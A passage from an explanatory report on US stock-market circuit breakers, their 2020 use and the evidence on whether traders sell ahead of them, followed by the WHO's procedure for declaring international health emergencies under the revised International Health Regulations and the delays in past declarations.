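1. At 7:00 a.m., and again at 8:00, a central data processor calculates the day's three thresholds from the previous close and sends them to its subscribers. The processor's usual job is to combine prices from all the exchanges into a public feed.
2. From 9:30 it receives a new value of the S&P 500 every second. Three separate feeds carry the number, so that the processor can switch if one fails.
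3. When the index crosses a threshold, the processor sends out a breach message.
4. The exchange on which each stock has its primary listing then issues a halt message for that stock, which goes to every venue.

This sequence ran four times in March 2020, and each time it stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds. The options exchanges, whose rules require them to halt when the stock exchanges do, stopped trading in about 900,000 series of options. They halted slightly late, and cancelled about 5,000 trades in total that had gone through after the stock exchanges stopped.

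The otherwise automatic system relied on a telephone call to stop trading in S&P 500 futures, one of its largest markets. CME, the Chicago exchange where these futures trade, does not subscribe to the data feed that carries the breach message. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call that the New York Stock Exchange had opened when a breach looked likely, and then stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded. CME let those trades stand.

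CME also has its own price limits. Outside regular hours, its S&P 500 futures could fall by at most 5%, after which they could still trade, but not below the limit price. They reached this limit overnight before three of the four halts in March 2020. In October 2020, CME widened it to 7% to match Level 1. It also began reopening futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, so that stock traders would have a current futures price before stocks reopened.

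The circuit breakers depend on a single index, the S&P 500, which a private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates. The exchanges considered using a traded product instead, such as a large fund that tracks the index. They kept the index because a burst of orders in one product can push its price away from the value of the underlying stocks, which could trigger a halt by mistake. They recommended that a separate organisation maintain a backup calculation. The data processors run tests of the sequence four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two. In 2019, preparations for the first test of the morning after a Level 3 closure revealed that the main exchanges had been planning to open in different ways.

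### Pauses for single stocks

A collapse in one company's shares does not trigger a market-wide breaker. In the flash crash, most securities stayed within 10% of their price at 2:40 p.m., but some traded as low as one cent. The exchanges responded with limit up-limit down (LULD), which covers stocks individually. It bars trades outside a band around each stock's recent price, which is based on the preceding five minutes (LULD Operating Committee, *LULD 2025 Annual Report*). If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the stock's primary exchange must pause trading in it.

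Limit up-limit down reacts to a sudden move in either direction, while the market-wide breaker reacts only to falls, however slowly they build up. On 18 March 2020 the market fell for about two hours before its loss reached the 7% threshold.

### Trading through the night

The market-wide breaker depends on an index that the processor starts monitoring at 9:30 a.m., and the regular session ends at 4:00 p.m. Five US exchanges have conditional approval to trade overnight as well, so stocks could trade 23 hours a day, five days a week. *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (Walia, 2026) gives 6 December 2026 as the scheduled start.

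The SEC approved new protections for these hours in August 2026, but they apply only to individual stocks. Under the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), a stock's overnight limits depend on two prices, its official close and its last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. Between 9:00 p.m. and 4:00 a.m., the stock cannot trade more than 20% below the lower price or more than 20% above the higher one. If a stock closes at $100 and its last standard-sized trade by 7:45 is at $90, it can trade overnight only between $72 and $120. Reaching a limit does not itself pause trading. The primary exchange may halt the stock at its discretion, and any such halt lasts for the rest of the night.

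The exchanges left out an automatic stop at night because they had no reliable way to restart trading, as they explained in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). A daytime pause ends with an auction, and they expected too few traders to be active at night for an auction to work.

Even these bands do not apply from 4:00 to 9:30 a.m., because companies often publish results then and the exchanges want prices to adjust freely. The evening session from 4:00 to 8:00 p.m. also falls outside both sets of bands. The 23-hour day therefore has 6.5 hours with the market-wide breaker, 7 hours with only the fixed 20% bands, and 9.5 hours with neither. A 20% fall in every S&P 500 stock would close the market in the daytime, but overnight it would not trigger an automatic halt. The limits on CME's futures would restrain part of the market but would not stop anyone from selling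 shares.

This gap is small by volume. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) puts overnight trading, which already takes place on four private systems, at about 0.9% of shares traded. The exchanges estimate that the new bands would affect roughly one security on an ordinary night. But in S&P 500 futures, the overnight share of price movement is larger than the share of trading. Gupta's *23×5 trading begins Dec 6* reports a Bloomberg analysis in which the hours from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. had about 5% of the trading in these futures and 14% of the daily variance in their price. The exchanges plan to replace the overnight bands with a more flexible version in 2027. Whether to extend the market-wide breaker is still undecided. MEMX's *Member Poll Results* describes how the exchange, one of the five, surveyed traders about changing it. *Extended Trading Hours*, a guide from the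 securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, lists breakers for continuous sessions among the open questions.

### No breaker beyond the border

Each country halts its own markets, and no worldwide circuit breaker exists. When trading stopped in New York at 9:34 a.m. on 9 March 2020, the London Stock Exchange was open and had no duty to halt trading too. Canada's halt in 2001 likewise needed a Canadian order.

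The selling that day had also begun abroad. After Saudi Arabia announced plans to raise output, oil prices collapsed as Asian markets opened, which was Sunday evening in New York. S&P 500 futures fell to their limit in Chicago overnight, but the US breaker could not trigger until the stock exchanges opened on Monday morning.

US exchanges can act on one signal because they share an index, a data processor and regular trading hours, and because the SEC approves all their rules. Even within the United States, the link to futures markets, which have a different regulator, was a telephone call. Exchanges in different countries have no common regulator and keep different hours, so governments would have to agree on what would trigger a worldwide halt and who could announce it.

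## Do circuit breakers work, and do traders act ahead of them?

Circuit breakers reliably stop trading, but whether they calm markets is much less clear. The US market-wide breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and the exchanges that wrote the rule judged it a success. Some economists think the market would probably have functioned without the halts, and that the prospect of a halt makes traders sell sooner. China's regulator suspended the country's breaker in January 2016 after four trading days because it had closed the market early on two of them.

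### The four halts of March 2020

All four were Level 1 halts, which a 7% fall triggers, and they came within eight trading days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The table gives the S&P 500's falls from the previous day's close.

| Date | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
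| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group studied the halts at the SEC's request and reported in March 2021. Its members came from the exchanges and FINRA, with six advisers from investment and trading firms such as BlackRock and Citadel Securities. The group concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm".

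There is good evidence that the breaker worked as intended. Apart from the late trades in futures and options, trading stopped where it was supposed to, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Traders also came back: on the three days with morning halts, the opening and reopening auctions together were on average about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January 2020.

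The evidence that halts calm markets is weaker. The Working Group measured how much quoted prices moved from one second to the next. These movements were unusually large on the days with halts and shrank quickly after trading reopened. The group concluded that they fell close to their level in January 2020, before the turmoil began, but its detailed analysis supports this only for exchange-traded funds and similar products. For company shares, the movements settled at about the level of the other turbulent days between late February and 1 May.

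The group recommended making the rule permanent with the same thresholds and 15-minute halts. It also wanted every exchange to require designated trading firms to join at least one test a year, and every market to limit the trades it reported after a halt began.

### What happened after trading reopened

The World Federation of Exchanges, the global trade body for exchanges, reached a similar conclusion about the same four halts. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* summarises its study of stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500. After the halts, returns steadied, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative, with much the same results for stocks in the index and those outside it. However, firms that supply liquidity by standing ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a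 single stock.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change around a halt with the change in a comparison group to subtract whatever would have happened anyway. It finds that the halts increased volatility immediately after reopening and widened the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller will accept. But they also raised trading volume, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The paper concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market despite making conditions worse at first. A market-wide halt stops every US stock at once, so no US stock can serve as an untouched comparison, and the result depends on how good the substitute comparison group is.

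These findings can all be true. The exchanges and their trade body mostly compared the market after a halt with the market just before it, when prices were falling fast, so conditions would often have looked better a little later even if the halt had done nothing.

EU exchanges use only single-stock breakers, which provide many more halts to study. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the EU's markets regulator, counted 8,896 halts between April and December 2016. More than a thousand came on a single day, after the UK voted to leave the EU. The paper compared the ten minutes before and after a halt. On average, volatility was lower afterwards, but bid-ask spreads were wider, which made trading more expensive.

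To get ten uninterrupted minutes before and after each halt, they excluded halts that came in quick succession or near the start or end of the day, leaving 4,250 halts. They describe halts in quick succession as the clearest cases of market stress, so their main result applies best to milder cases.

Guillaumie and colleagues also found what they call a "hidden" circuit breaker. When a share's main exchange paused trading, other venues could keep trading it, but activity there fell drastically because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a new price. A halt can therefore spread to venues where the exchange that ordered it has no authority, provided that traders there rely on that exchange for prices.

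### Why four halts prove little

The four US halts are a small sample, all from one crisis and at one threshold. Policy measures could also have calmed the market. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero on 15 March and announced a lending facility on 17 March, the day the White House backed direct payments to individuals.

There is no good comparison either, because the market has not fallen 7% without a halt since the exchanges introduced the present limits on single stocks. The Working Group counted only 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 fell at least 7% below its previous close. Only the four in March 2020 came after those limits, and the breaker halted trading on all four.

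The exchanges were also judging their own rule, and their trade body was judging its members' rule. They may still be right, since they had the best data and the Working Group declined to draw any conclusion about the 20% threshold, for which it had no cases. But Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, looked at the same events and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the threshold.

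### Do traders sell before a halt?

Chen's larger concern is the magnet effect, the hypothesis that traders rush to sell as a halt nears and so trigger it. The economist Subrahmanyam set it out in 1994 with a model in which traders who would otherwise have spread their sales over time sell early because they fear being unable to trade later.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors cannot adjust their holdings when news arrives during a halt, so they want to hold less stock when the halt begins. The price has to fall to attract buyers. That fall brings the price closer to the threshold that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely and gives the remaining holders more reason to sell.

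The researchers tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the market approached the threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises, and trading volume was abnormally high. This approach has the advantage of not relying on the four halts alone. The pattern fits the magnet effect, but it is hard to separate from traders' ordinary alarm at a falling market. A market near the 7% threshold has already fallen a long way, and steep falls tend to bring heavy, volatile trading whether or not there is a breaker.

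The evidence from March 2020 points against the magnet effect, which predicts that traders will rush to trade just before a halt. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%. On 16 March it fell 12.18% and turned back before reaching 13%. On the other three days with halts it fell past 7% but stopped well short of 13%. The Working Group took this to mean that the thresholds had little influence on where prices settled. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

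The near misses don't rule out a magnet effect, because the hypothesis is that a nearby threshold makes a halt more likely, not certain. Three of the four halts were also poor tests, since futures had already hit their overnight limit and the index crossed the 7% threshold within six minutes of the opening. Only on 18 March did traders have a couple of hours of regular trading to watch the index approach the threshold.

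Even the recovery after the halts is ambiguous. On most of the four days, more individual stocks were paused after reopening for rising too fast than for falling too fast. The halt may have given buyers time to gather, or fear of the halt may have pushed prices too low beforehand.

Earlier studies of limits on single stocks are just as divided. In the review by Guillaumie and colleagues, a study of Taiwan found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one, while a study of India found that trading sped up only near the lower limit. The best-designed test in the review is probably by Brogaard and Roshak. The SEC had introduced US single-stock breakers in stages, so they could compare stocks that had a breaker with stocks that did not yet have one. They found no magnet effect. Well-informed traders held back some of their trading before the price came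 near the threshold, and extreme price moves became rarer and less severe. But this result may not apply to market-wide breakers, because a brief pause in one stock is a much smaller threat to an investor than the closure of the whole market.

Recent research has examined more trading halts, but only from the same crisis. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) modelled trading before nine halts in six countries, all in March 2020.

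### China's four-day breaker

China introduced its circuit breaker after a crash. The CSI 300, an index covering about 70% of the value of the country's stock market, fell 45% between June and August 2015. In December the securities regulator announced a breaker for stocks and index futures, to start on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in either direction would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

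Jian, Zhu and colleagues report the timing of the halts in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m., which halted trading for 15 minutes. It was down 7% at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed, which closed the market. On Thursday 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening. The index was down 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors could trade for roughly 13 minutes that day.

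The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, and the CSI 300 rose 2% the next day. The market had lost more than 10% of its value in four trading days.

Investors had another reason to sell that week. In July 2015 the authorities had banned anyone who owned more than 5% of a mainland company from selling shares for six months. According to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017), the ban was due to expire on Friday 8 January, and some analysts expected sales of more than 1 trillion yuan to follow. An investor who believed them would have wanted to sell first, even without a circuit breaker.

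### The gap between a pause and a closed market

Critics usually say that the Chinese rule's two thresholds were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day. In the United States, the gap between the first pause and closure for the day is 13 points.

A simple comparison shows how a narrow gap could reward early selling. Suppose an investor wants to sell at some point today. If she waits and the market stays open, she expects to get a better price, worth *b*. If the market closes before she sells, she expects to lose *L* by the next morning. With *q* as the chance of closure, selling at once is better when

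*q·L* > (1 − *q*)·*b*

With invented figures of 1% for *b* and 4% for *L*, selling at once is better whenever the chance of closure is above 20%. If the second threshold instead brought another 15-minute pause, which might cost her only 0.5%, the chance of a pause would have to be above 67%.

Narrowing the gap raises *q*, because a little more selling is then enough to close the market. Each sale also raises *q* for the investors who have not yet sold, so people who were content to wait may decide to sell even if they don't think shares are overpriced.

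The US thresholds were also less than three percentage points apart on 27 October 1997, when the breaker halted trading twice. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, people in the industry later believed that selling after the first halt might have increased because the thresholds were so close and traders faced the prospect of the market closing for the day.

The explanation is plausible, but research on China has not settled it. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* uses intraday data and finds no magnet effect between the two thresholds. Wang, Kim and colleagues found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. They also report that unequal information and a mismatch between buyers and sellers influenced the magnet effect near the trigger levels. The market traded for fewer than ten minutes between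 the first halt and closure over the two days combined, which is very little evidence for either conclusion.

Jian and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only the approach to the first threshold. They compared 624 minutes of futures trading under the breaker with 2,700 minutes from the ten trading days before it. As the index neared the 5% threshold, sudden jumps in futures prices became more likely, but prices did not become more likely to fall from one minute to the next, and ordinary volatility did not rise. CSI 300 futures had ten jumps under the breaker and 13 in the earlier period, and the average jump was more than twice as large under the breaker. Each percentage point closer to the threshold added about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of a jump in a given minute, which averaged 1.6%. Demand for immediate trades also rose near the threshold, but the supply of standing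 offers did not.

They found no such link in a period without the breaker, even though the index fell far enough in that period to have triggered one. This is the best evidence of a magnet effect in China, but it comes from ten jumps in four days, and the link was not statistically significant for one of the three futures contracts they tested. They also treat the breaker as the main change in January, which gives too little weight to the expiring ban on sales.

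Chen instead attributes the Chinese failure to the 5% threshold, which he thinks was too tight for such a volatile market, where ordinary news could push prices close to it. If he is right, widening the gap without raising the first threshold would have solved only part of the problem. Two days of trading are too few to separate the effect of the tight threshold from the effects of the narrow gap and the expiring ban.

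In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited China when it recommended raising the first US circuit-breaker threshold from 7% to 10%. After March 2020, the only person who sat on both that subcommittee and the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group agreed that raising the threshold was unnecessary.

### Should the trigger be public?

Guillaumie and colleagues found that about half of the EU trading venues they examined publish their circuit breaker thresholds. They found no clear evidence on whether publication makes markets more or less stable. Nervous holders can use a public threshold to decide when to sell before a halt. But potential buyers also want to know when a halt will start and how long it will last, and they may stay away if they can't tell.

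Exchanges can keep part of the rule uncertain. On many EU venues, the auction that follows a halt ends at a random moment after an undisclosed minimum period. Random halts would weaken the magnet effect because nobody could time a sale to beat one. However, honest investors couldn't plan around them either.

Another option is to change what the trigger measures. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by a set level of volatility raises volatility beforehand less than one triggered by a set price. Chen similarly wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading. But deciding what counts as disorderly would bring back some of the judgement and delay that an automatic rule is meant to avoid.

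Publishing a trigger can change what people do before it is reached, but not always for the worse. In Brogaard and Roshak's study, informed traders became more cautious near a threshold, and there was no obvious rush to trade ahead of the halts in March 2020, when the next step was a 15-minute pause. The strongest reason for concern comes from China, where the next step after the first halt was to close the market until the following day. A published trigger is therefore probably safe when a halt does little harm to the people caught in it and the next threshold is far away. This applies to traders who want to avoid getting stuck, not to someone who wants to cause a halt or do damage just short of one.

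## How does the WHO declare an international health emergency?

The Director-General of the WHO alone decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern. He must consult the country where it is happening, and a committee of experts advises him, but neither can veto his decision. He cannot close a border or order a lockdown under the International Health Regulations (IHR).

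Countries agreed to this arrangement in advance, in some cases by not objecting. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, 2025) traces the rules to 1951 and the present version to a 2005 revision. Work on that revision sped up after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, adopts each revision, which then binds every country that does not reject it by a deadline.

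### How an outbreak reaches the WHO

The procedure normally starts with the government of the country where the outbreak is. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of the rules, which sort events into three groups. Governments must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or human influenza of a new subtype. They must always assess certain other diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, using four questions in Annex 2. They must also use these questions to assess any other event of potential international concern, whatever its cause.

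The questions are, in substance:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to any two of the four questions must notify the WHO. This is a low threshold, particularly because of the fourth question. Under the annex's non-binding guidance, the answer to that question is yes if foreign officials or international media have asked for more information. An unusual illness that foreign journalists are asking about could therefore require notification even if it has done little harm so far.

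The government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event, not of the first case. A separate provision requires national authorities to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. The government sends the notification through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that must be reachable at all times. It must then keep sending the information it has, such as laboratory results, case and death counts, and the measures it is taking.

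### The four questions applied to Ebola in 2026

On Sunday 17 May 2026, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) reports that, as of the day before, Ituri province in the eastern DRC had eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Uganda had two confirmed cases, both in people who had travelled from the DRC, one of whom had died. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, for which there was no approved vaccine or treatment.

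| Question | Answer | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Serious? | Yes | 80 suspected deaths; at least four health workers had died; no approved vaccine or treatment |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Arguable | Unusual clusters of deaths, but in a country with a long history of Ebola |
| Risk of international spread? | Yes | Infected travellers had already reached Kampala, the Ugandan capital |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Almost certainly yes | Questions from foreign officials or media are enough |

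The second answer is debatable because this was the DRC's 17th Ebola outbreak, according to The National's *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of 'worse' pandemic* (2026), and the country's forests are a natural reservoir of the virus. But the outbreak passes the test even if the answer is no, since two of the other answers would be enough. Congolese officials would have had less information when they made their own assessment, and may not have known about the cases in Uganda. The deaths among health workers and the lack of a vaccine would still have indicated a serious event, and movement across the border would have indicated a risk of spread.

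Uganda had its own duty to report, because a country that finds imported cases must, as far as practicable, tell the WHO within 24 hours about the risk they reveal in another country. If a government hides an outbreak, a neighbour may therefore still report it.

### Reports from other sources

The WHO can also act on unofficial reports. Its system for finding them, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, helps more than 110 countries spot new threats, according to the WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. Before acting on such a report, the WHO must consult the government concerned and try to get it to verify the facts. The government has 24 hours to reply and provide the public health information it has.

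The WHO must then offer to help assess the danger. If the government refuses, the WHO should share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough to justify it. The 2024 amendments changed the wording from "may" share to "should" share.

In other respects the rules protect a government that reports. The WHO generally cannot share the government's information with all other countries until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that local control measures are likely to fail. This confidentiality probably makes governments more willing to report early, but it can also delay warnings to other countries.

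### The Director-General's decision

An outbreak that passes the Annex 2 test becomes an international emergency only if the Director-General finds that it is an "extraordinary event", that its international spread puts other countries at risk, and that it may require a coordinated international response. The IHR do not define "extraordinary". In May 2026 the WHO gave the lack of approved vaccines and treatments as its reason for using the word.

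Article 12 describes how he reaches a decision:

1. He consults the affected country about his preliminary view that an emergency exists.
2. If the country agrees, he asks an Emergency Committee what he should recommend to governments.
3. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the question of whether there is an emergency goes through the committee procedure too.
4. He makes the final decision himself.

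The Director-General chooses the committee's members, mostly from a standing roster of experts, and should include at least one nominated by the affected country. That country can present its case to the committee, which may meet by video, but it cannot ask for a postponement to do so. The Director-General must then weigh the country's information, the Annex 2 test, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to traffic. The rules do not rank these factors. He can overrule the committee, but he must send every country its views and membership along with his decision, so they will know if he has.

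The 2026 declaration came before the committee had met. *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency*, a dpa-AFX news agency report, says that the WHO still had to convene it. This fits the second step, in which the committee advises only on recommendations. It is harder to reconcile with the list of factors, because the Director-General cannot weigh advice he has not yet received. Perhaps the committee's advice is a factor only when it has given some. The committee met later, and WHO (2026) updated its recommendations afterwards.

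If officials took the full 48 hours to assess a report and 24 hours to notify the WHO, then disputed the Director-General's view for another 48 hours, five days would pass before the committee considered whether there was an emergency. The IHR set no deadline for the committee. Most epidemics grow slowly enough that such a delay would do less harm than it would have done on 11 September 2001, but it can still do serious harm.

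### What a declaration does

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which the IHR define as "non-binding advice". They lapse after three months unless he extends them. The recommendations listed in the IHR for travellers range from no special measures, to vaccination checks, contact tracing and quarantine, to refusing entry to people who may be infected. Those for goods go as far as seizure and destruction. When choosing what to recommend, he must consider whether a less restrictive measure would protect health well enough.

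The WHO's advice in May 2026 was largely about treatment, surveillance and preparation. It asked the DRC and Uganda to activate their emergency systems, expand laboratory testing and set up specialised treatment centres, and it asked neighbouring countries to prepare rapid response teams. It recommended screening people as they left the affected areas but advised other countries not to close their borders. It argued that closures had no scientific support and could push travellers towards unmonitored informal crossings.

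If the WHO had recommended closing those borders, they would still have been open until each government acted. The IHR recognise that states have a sovereign right to make and carry out their own health laws. The IHR are binding and require governments to notify the WHO of outbreaks, answer its questions and explain certain restrictions, but they don't require governments to follow its recommendations.

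A declaration has a few other legal effects. It lifts the main limit on sharing a country's information and, since the 2024 amendments, obliges the WHO to coordinate the international response and work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and other health products. Habibi and colleagues warn that this last duty could be a "poisoned chalice", because access to medicines depends on patents, money and purchasing power, over which the WHO has too little authority.

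### When a country goes further than the advice

Article 43 lets countries take stricter measures than the WHO recommends. The measures must protect health at least as well as the WHO's recommendations would, and must not restrict travel or intrude on people more than a reasonable alternative would. Countries must base them on scientific principles and the available evidence, including any WHO guidance.

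If one of the DRC's neighbours had closed its border in May 2026, its government would have had to inform the WHO within 48 hours of the closure and give its health reasons, because refusing entry counts as a significant interference with international traffic. The WHO would have shared these reasons with other countries. It could then have asked the government to reconsider, as WHO's *IHR Travel & Trade Measures* explains. The DRC could have requested talks, and the neighbour would have had to review the closure within three months.

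The neighbour would probably have struggled to justify the closure, because the WHO argued that closures lacked scientific support. But it could have kept the border closed throughout. The WHO can only ask a government to reconsider, whereas a court can strike down an FAA emergency order. Countries that disagree over a measure are supposed to negotiate, and arbitration is compulsory only for those that have accepted it.

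### What changed in 2024

The COVID-19 pandemic led countries to amend the IHR. More than 100 countries proposed or endorsed over 300 amendments, and after fifteen months of negotiation, countries agreed on a small fraction of these. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreed amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. They took effect on 19 September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them, except for four countries that have a later date because they rejected an earlier set of amendments.

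The best-known change is a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. Until September 2025 a PHEIC was the highest alert available, and Business Today still described it that way in May 2026. The Director-General must now consider, each time he declares a PHEIC, whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The cause must be a communicable disease, which excludes, for example, a chemical release, although a chemical release could in principle be a PHEIC. The event must also meet all four of these conditions:

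- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It is exceeding the capacity of those countries' health systems, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or there is a high risk that it will.
- It requires rapid, equitable and closer international coordination, involving the whole of government and society.

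Because a high risk is enough for the first three conditions, the Director-General does not have to wait for damage before declaring an emergency. He still has to decide what counts as a high risk and how wide the spread has to be. In May 2026, the WHO found that the Ebola outbreak did not meet the criteria, although The National reports that the WHO saw a high risk of spread to countries bordering the DRC. It may have thought that spread to those countries would not be wide enough, or that another condition was not met.

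The new alert adds little legal force so far, since its recommendations are no more binding than those for an ordinary PHEIC. Habibi and colleagues expect that it might trigger obligations under a separate pandemic agreement, such as sharing samples of a virus and the benefits of research on it, but they call this largely uncertain. Countries adopted the agreement in May 2025. In February 2026 they were still negotiating the annex on sharing, which they had to adopt before any of them could sign the agreement.

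The amendments also require each country to designate a National IHR Authority to coordinate how its government carries out the rules. The existing Focal Point mainly passes messages between the WHO and the rest of the government, though a country may give both jobs to one body. Habibi and colleagues explain that coordination was often confined to the national health agency, which caused problems in acute emergencies. Closing an airport or paying for quarantine usually involves other ministries. A new committee of all the countries in the system will meet at least every two years to help them apply the rules, but it has no power to punish countries that don't comply.

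Annex 2 also changed, and now lists clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared.

### A judged trigger and a power to advise

The stock market's circuit breaker can rely on a single number because a given fall in the S&P 500 means much the same thing every time, whereas the significance of a case count depends on the disease and the place. One case of smallpox would be more alarming than a thousand cases of cholera in a country where cholera is common. The IHR's closest equivalent to a circuit breaker is the rule that countries must report even a single case of certain diseases to the WHO, but this triggers only a notification. In the World Health Assembly resolution that adopted the 2024 changes, *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, countries asked the WHO to develop a risk assessment approach for declaring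 emergencies and to review it regularly. This could make declarations more consistent, but someone would still have to judge each outbreak.

The Director-General is in this respect closer to Ben Sliney, who also had no threshold to go by. But Sliney had a control point, which international travel lacks. Countries delegated only the power to declare an emergency and give advice, so they kept control of their own borders. That is probably a large part of why nearly all of them have accepted the arrangement.

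A mistaken declaration also does less direct harm than a mistaken halt, because it stops nothing by itself. It can still do serious indirect harm if other governments respond with travel bans, and most of that harm falls on the country that reported the outbreak.

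## Do health declarations come in time, and do states follow them?

The WHO has declared nine international health emergencies since 2009. For outbreaks with a clear starting date, the declaration came between a week and almost a year after the WHO first learned of the outbreak. WHO officials and advisers have sometimes delayed a declaration partly because they feared that other countries would close their borders. Governments often impose travel restrictions against the WHO's advice, and they face no penalty.

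### Nine emergencies

The table's counts start on the day the WHO first learned of each outbreak, which is not always the day of a formal notification. For COVID-19, WHO staff found a public notice from Wuhan's health commission and asked China to verify it.

| Emergency | WHO learned of it | Declared | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Polio | No single report | 5 May 2014 | – |
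| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Zika and birth defects | Late October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | About 100 |
| Ebola, eastern DRC | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
| Mpox, new strain | No single report | 14 August 2024 | – |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 |

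The median of the seven measurable delays is 77 days, but some of the starting dates are open to argument. For Zika, the count could start in May 2015, when Brazil confirmed the virus, or in October, when it reported the rise in babies born with unusually small heads that the emergency concerned. A long delay is not always a mistake, since an outbreak may threaten other countries only later. The 2018 Ebola outbreak stayed inside the DRC for ten months before it reached Uganda.

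The 2026 declaration was the fastest since 2009. According to WHO (2026), the organisation received an alert about an unknown illness on 5 May, and a laboratory identified the Bundibugyo virus on 15 May. The Director-General declared the emergency within two days, while WHO staff were still following up with both governments on the official notification. The same page dates the decision to 16 May, a day before the published statement. The Emergency Committee met on 19 May and agreed with him (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

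Most of the delay came from identifying the disease. The first known patient fell ill on 24 April, eleven days before the alert, and the laboratory result came ten days after it. The first 20 samples tested negative because the standard rapid test cannot detect this virus. WHO calls the time from first illness to laboratory result a four-week detection gap, although its dates are about three weeks apart. Once the result was in, WHO could have saved at most two days by deciding faster.

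### West Africa, 2014

Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, and by the end of the month the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the outbreak's geographical spread was unprecedented. The WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, after about 1,700 confirmed and suspected cases and more than 900 deaths in four countries.

Most of this delay came before the committee met. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, first convened it on 6 August, and it took two days. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that internal emails showed senior officials had discussed a declaration in June but held back because they worried it would anger the affected countries, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. An outside panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, reviewed the response in 2015 and criticised "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration.

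The discretion therefore worked badly in 2014. Chan did not have to convene the committee when an outbreak reached a set threshold, so officials could weigh diplomatic costs against the danger for weeks without recording a formal decision. The epidemic infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,000, according to Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*. It is unknown how many deaths an earlier declaration would have prevented.

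### COVID-19, January 2020

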